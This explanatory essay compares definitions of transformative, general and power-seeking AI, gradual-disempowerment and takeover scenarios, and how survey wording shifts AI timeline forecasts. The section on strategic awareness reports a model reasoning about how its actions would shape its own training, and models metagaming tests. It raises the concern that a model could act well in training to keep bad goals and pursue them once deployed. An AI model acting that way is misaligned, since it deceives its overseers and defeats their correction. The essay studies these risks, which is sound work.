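Critch and Krueger expect most prepotent systems to be unsurvivable unless people work hard to make them safe. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, liquid water and complicated food, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. An unstoppable process that kept changing the planet would probably make it impossible to meet one of those needs eventually. This argument is only about extinction. If AI systems took permanent control but kept people alive and comfortable, Carlsmith would probably call it an existential catastrophe, but the systems would not be unsurvivable.

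Three imaginary systems show how much the terms differ. The first is a program that can only design chemical catalysts, which factories use to start a new industrial revolution. The second is a system that matches a well-educated adult at every mental task but costs $10,000 an hour to run, so nobody uses it. The third is a machine that can only build copies of itself from common minerals, but does so faster than people can destroy them.

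| Illustration | TAI | AGI | HLMI | APS-AI | Prepotent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst designer | Yes, by the rough definition | No | No | No: it does not plan | No: people could stop using it |
| Costly mind | No | Yes, by most definitions | No: it is not cheaper than people | No, unless it beats the best humans at something that brings power | No |
| Self-copying machine | Yes, once released | No | No | No: it has no strategic awareness | Yes |

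Only the self-copying machine is prepotent, and it is the least intelligent of the three. None of them is clearly an APS system. An APS system could be an agent that hacks better than any human, makes long-term plans and understands what it would gain by controlling a power grid. It wouldn't need to be an AGI. If its owners kept it well contained, it might change very little, and then it would be neither transformative nor prepotent.

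### Does a catastrophe need an agent?

Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because he thinks other kinds of harm are easier to contain. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI that doesn't seek power can do only as much damage as its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people try to stop it. So he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to correct the problem before it threatened humanity's future.

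Critch and Krueger think this kind of argument assumes more than it needs to. A virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal, because it only has to get past the immune system. Carlsmith accepts that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to what he fears than fallout is, but points out that they lack intelligence and agency. That answer is weak against something that copies itself very fast, which doesn't have to outwit the people fighting it if they run out of time.

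Critch and Krueger also describe a catastrophe that no single system causes. Autonomous corporations take over finance and manufacturing, then mining, oil drilling and forestry. Eventually they can sustain and expand an economy without people, who then have nothing to trade and no way to influence it. The machine economy as a whole has become prepotent, though nobody decided to build it. Its waste or its use of resources could make the planet unlivable.

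Critch compares the problem to pollution, which people produce for their own benefit but which harms everyone. According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, which quotes at length from an interview with Critch, he thinks extinction is more likely to come from side effects like these than from a failure to align individual systems. He also thinks that making one AI reliably obey one customer could bring the danger closer, because companies could then sell it widely.

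Carlsmith disagrees. He would feel "substantially better" if people could make individual systems behave as their designers intend, though he doesn't argue for this view. Both sides accept that many systems might be involved, and Carlsmith's premises count the power-seeking of all of them together. They differ partly over what has to go wrong. An autonomous mining company might plan and understand power well enough to be an APS system. But if it expanded exactly as its designers intended, it would not be misaligned in Carlsmith's sense, and his six premises would not cover the damage it did.

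*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the agentless view. Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental progress in AI could be enough to make people permanently lose their influence. As AI replaces people in the large systems that run society, those systems come under less pressure to serve human needs. The losses reinforce one another, because economic power gives influence over regulation, which brings more economic power. Eventually, people might be unable even to feed and protect themselves.

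*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which AI takes over the jobs people live on until they can't afford basic necessities. It classifies the risk as unintentional and involving many agents, and concludes that much of the work of managing it would have to happen after the technology is in use. This is a useful description of the risk, but not evidence that it is large.

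The main difficulty is explaining why people would let this happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. In one of the futures it criticizes, AI systems come to run society and people never challenge them. Carlsmith gives reasons to expect a challenge. After serious incidents, governments might pass laws, companies might recall products and countries might reach agreements, much as nuclear accidents led the United States and others to use less nuclear power.

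However, people may notice a problem and still be unable to fix it. Carlsmith warns that careful developers will fall behind careless ones if safety is expensive and nobody coordinates, and a company that refuses to replace its staff could face the same pressure. A machine economy in its early years would not meet Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotent AI, because people could still shut it down if they agreed to. The disagreement is about whether they would agree before it could supply and defend itself without them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a coherent way for this to go wrong without any system seeking power, so an agent doesn't seem strictly necessary. Their case that this is likely is weaker, because people would have to fail to respond for a long time.

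### Are current models strategically aware?

In 2021 Carlsmith thought existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. By his standard, a strategically aware system could answer questions about its own situation roughly as accurately as a person could. For example, it could say what would happen if it resisted being shut down. It would also use that understanding when making plans.

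Recent models meet part of that standard. While reading transcripts of routine tests, Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, how its actions would affect future models. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), they report that the model sometimes reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The test environments did not mention training or future models.

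Their best guess is that the habit grew out of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it is being tested or rewarded as well as about the task. OpenAI has seen elaborate metagaming in its own models by the end of reinforcement learning meant to improve their capabilities. The reasoning isn't always accurate. In a safety test that rewards refusing dangerous instructions, a model may realize that it is in a safety test but conclude that the test rewards obedience. Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness requires reasonable accuracy, so a mistake like that counts against a model having it.

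A model may also know the consequences of an action without that knowledge affecting what it does. The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes "consequence knowledge", the ability to explain what would happen, from "consequence salience", how much that knowledge guides the model when it acts. It cites recent incidents as some evidence that models can have the knowledge without acting on it, for instance after working for a long time to get past an obstacle. Such a model could answer Carlsmith's questions well and still not use the answers in its plans.

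GLM-5.3 did sometimes use them, which is better evidence of strategic awareness than a correct quiz answer would be. It is not evidence of misaligned power-seeking, because the model's reasoning was about its own training rather than control over people, and it treated the goals it was protecting as ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman are concerned because a model with bad goals could reason the same way. It could behave well throughout training so that its goals survived, then pursue them once it was in use.

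## How the choice of definition changes a forecast

An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Sarma and colleagues use this example to explain their three stages. At the capability stage, a system with a given ability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. At the deployment stage, people use that ability in widely available products or in their ordinary work. At the transformation stage, the system starts to affect productivity, jobs or international security on a large scale. Computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast transformation, so the 15 years between the two dates may be the time adoption takes.

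Even forecasts of the same stage can be decades apart, depending on how someone words the question.

### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. The combined forecast from the 1,714 answers about HLMI was a 10 percent chance that it would be feasible by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. For FAOL, the combined forecast from 774 answers was 10 percent by 2037 and 50 percent by 2116. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what machines could do and to ignore adoption, so slow adoption should not account for the 69-year gap between the two 50 percent dates.

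The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, says the contrast "makes no sense", because machines that did every task better than people could also do every job. He would use the 2047 date and treat 2116 as meaningful only in comparison with other surveys that used the same wording. But no researcher gave both dates, because some respondents answered the HLMI question and others the FAOL question, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The two groups were similar, which suggests that the wording caused the contradiction. If wording can move the answer by decades, the 2047 date may also be unreliable.

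Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In their January 2024 preprint, they add that people may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Some may also have taken FAOL to require adoption, despite the instructions.

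When asked about single occupations, respondents expected machines to be able to replace both surgeons and AI researchers later than the other group expected HLMI. The later forecasts for FAOL therefore can't be due only to a few jobs that are unusually hard to automate. Physical work doesn't explain them well either, since AI researchers do little of it. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work. Thinking about a whole job, rather than a list of tasks, seems to make people expect automation later.

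### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also asked about HLMI in two ways. They asked about half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI, and the rest how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. People who gave years put the 50 percent point 17 years away, in 2040, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and Grace and colleagues do not know which way of asking is more accurate.

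This difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Those two dates can still be compared, because both surveys combined the same two kinds of question.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must also use judgment to fit a curve to each person's three answers and to combine the curves. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves. Their forecast of 2047 is the year the averaged curve reaches 50 percent, which isn't necessarily the date a typical respondent would give.

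### Newer forecasts

Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results of a later edition of the survey, from 2024, were "coming soon", but they do not appear to have been published.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey that asked a smaller panel about both AI's abilities and its effects. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much as human labor, so it could qualify as AGI but be too expensive to meet Karnofsky's jobs condition.

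The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore half of 80 percent, or 40 percent, so reporting "a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast. Similarly, the overall chance by 2039 is about 20 percent.

The institute also asked experts how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, they gave a 24 percent chance that it would be comparable to agriculture and an 11 percent chance that it would be in the next category up, with the rise of humans. That is a 35 percent chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's, which is roughly what "transformative" means. So these experts seem to think AI is more likely to transform the world by 2040 than to be a recognized AGI by then. The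 comparison is rough, because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it fits Karnofsky's view that AI could be transformative without being general.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses "HLMI" differently, for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and reports a median date of 2030 from an earlier group of forecasters. Different people made the 2030 and 2047 forecasts, so the 17-year gap can't simply be attributed to physical work.

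| Forecast | What has to happen | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Cotra (2022) | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Karnofsky (2021) | Transformative AI | 2060 |
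| Grace and colleagues, FAOL | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The dates for Cotra and Karnofsky come from Grace and colleagues' review of other forecasts. Grace and colleagues warn that AGI and transformative AI are not necessarily the same event, so two rows may show different dates even if the forecasters agree.

### From ability to effect

The 2023 survey also asked how likely machine intelligence would be to dramatically speed up global technological improvement, "e.g. by a factor of ten", after HLMI. According to AI Impacts, the median answers from 298 researchers were 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within thirty.

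These answers can turn a forecast of ability into a rough forecast of effect. A 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047, multiplied by a 20 percent chance of a speed-up within two years, gives a 10 percent chance of a speed-up by 2049. Using the thirty-year answer gives 40 percent by 2077. Both results are minimums, since HLMI could arrive after 2047 and still speed up progress by 2049 or 2077, or progress could speed up without it. The calculation assumes that the chance of a speed-up within a given time is the same whether HLMI arrives early or late.

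Mowshowitz thinks an enormous speed-up would obviously follow once machines did everything, including research, better than people. That is plausible over thirty years but less clear over two, because HLMI requires only that such machines be feasible. Someone would still have to build enough of them, and some experiments would still be slow.

Economists expect much smaller effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, somewhat above the usual medium-run forecast of 2.0 percent. The survey also asked respondents to imagine "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap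 and reliable as people. In that scenario, economists forecast annual growth of 3.5 percent by 2050, and the expert groups together forecast about 4 percent.

AI like that, able to do most jobs as cheaply as people, would probably meet Karnofsky's jobs condition for transformative AI. But it would fall far short of Cotra's definition, because an economy growing at 3.5 percent a year takes 20 years to double, compared with less than four years at the lowest growth rate in Cotra's range.

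Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and less because they expect different rates of AI progress. METR (2025) reports a similar dispute about whether automating AI research would transform the economy. Much of the disagreement about growth would therefore remain even if experts knew exactly when HLMI would arrive.

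Part of the dispute may come from the difference between "most tasks" and "every task". Suppose that every product needs all kinds of work in fixed proportions, that machines do their share for nothing, and that the workers they replace move to the remaining tasks:

| Share of work automated | Maximum increase in output | Extra growth if spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% a year |
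| 90% | 10 times | 12% a year |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% a year |

Only the last row reaches Cotra's 20 to 30 percent. Real economies are more flexible, since people can often do without a scarce service, but they also face energy and material limits that the example leaves out. The example shows how economists could reasonably expect modest growth from AI that does most work, while Trammell and Korinek find that automating *all* production would raise growth dramatically.

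### Using a forecast of one thing to predict another

In 2016, Karnofsky drew on surveys about HLMI when he estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. In 2021, Carlsmith listed forecasts of transformative AI, AGI and HLMI before estimating a 65 percent chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest, but people still use forecasts made under one definition when making estimates under another.

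Inferring one forecast from another is strictly valid when the first event guarantees the second. HLMI, as Grace and colleagues define it, would meet the jobs condition in Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047 must therefore give transformative AI, under that definition, at least a 50 percent chance by then. The HLMI forecast sets no upper limit, since transformative AI might come much earlier. It also sets no minimum under Karnofsky's rough definition, because governments could ban the machines before they changed anything.

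The survey's results are inconsistent if high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) guarantees full automation of labor (FAOL). FAOL should then be at least as likely as HLMI by 2047, but respondents gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by that year and FAOL a 50 percent chance only by 2116.

One event often makes another likely without guaranteeing it. For example, HLMI as Karnofsky defined it in 2016 might have been too expensive to meet his jobs condition. A forecaster can allow for this by multiplying probabilities. If HLMI has a 30 percent chance of arriving by some date and, if it arrives, a 90 percent chance of being cheap enough by then, transformative AI has at least a 27 percent chance. The reduction is small, and Karnofsky claimed only "at least 10 percent", so his use of the surveys was reasonable.

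Carlsmith's list is harder to use. None of its milestones guarantees an APS system, since transformative AI, AGI and even HLMI could all exist without agentic planning. An APS system could also arrive long before HLMI, because it needs only a few strong abilities. The forecasts for these milestones are therefore relevant evidence, but none of them sets a minimum or a maximum for his 65 percent estimate.

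### Abilities and the economy in 2026

Forecasts of a single ability can also differ widely from each other and from what happens. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. Their preprint gives a 50 percent chance of this within 27 years, or by about 2050. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 percent. One of these problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. If the proof that AGI Society credits to OpenAI's models needed no further human input, AI reached the milestone in September 2026, about 24 years before the date in the preprint.

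AI agents can also work alone for longer than they could a year ago. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 was nearly five hours, according to Sarma and colleagues. Huxiu gave a figure of about 12 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026.

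Even a date for "AI that can do a day's work" depends on how often the AI has to succeed, because the tasks it can complete are much shorter when it must be more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, and the median expert expected the longest to take people 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. During the survey, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

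Improvement seems to be broad as well as fast. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI's performance on text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. Ability rose steadily across many tasks instead of jumping in a few. If that continues, there may be no obvious day on which AI becomes able to do most office work, because the date would depend on the success rate required.

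AI is also helping with AI research. Sarma and colleagues report that when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the model "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". That description doesn't show how much faster the work went. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to measure this internally, because outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signals.

Effects on the wider economy are harder to see. In March 2026 Karger and colleagues wrote that AI might already be affecting some groups of workers, but that any overall effect was difficult to separate from ordinary fluctuations. Among the research they cite, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among young workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether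 employers had adopted AI. Davis found that employment in the most exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, though wages there had not fallen.

One explanation is that productivity may lag behind adoption, as it did with electricity, though perhaps for less time. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and that very capable AI might help to deploy itself. Still, signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a hospital around one, so the number of users is weak evidence of how soon productivity will rise.

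The other explanation is that the remaining human tasks will keep the effects small. AI might write software in an afternoon, but a company might then spend a year testing it and getting it approved. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues mention slow adoption, but also infrastructure bottlenecks, policy responses and an aging population.

The lack of a clear overall effect by early 2026 is weak evidence for either explanation, because AI that could do even several hours of skilled work had existed only briefly. If growth rises as companies adopt the models they already have, delay was the main obstacle. If growth stays low despite wide adoption and rises only when machines take over the remaining tasks, bottlenecks were holding it back.
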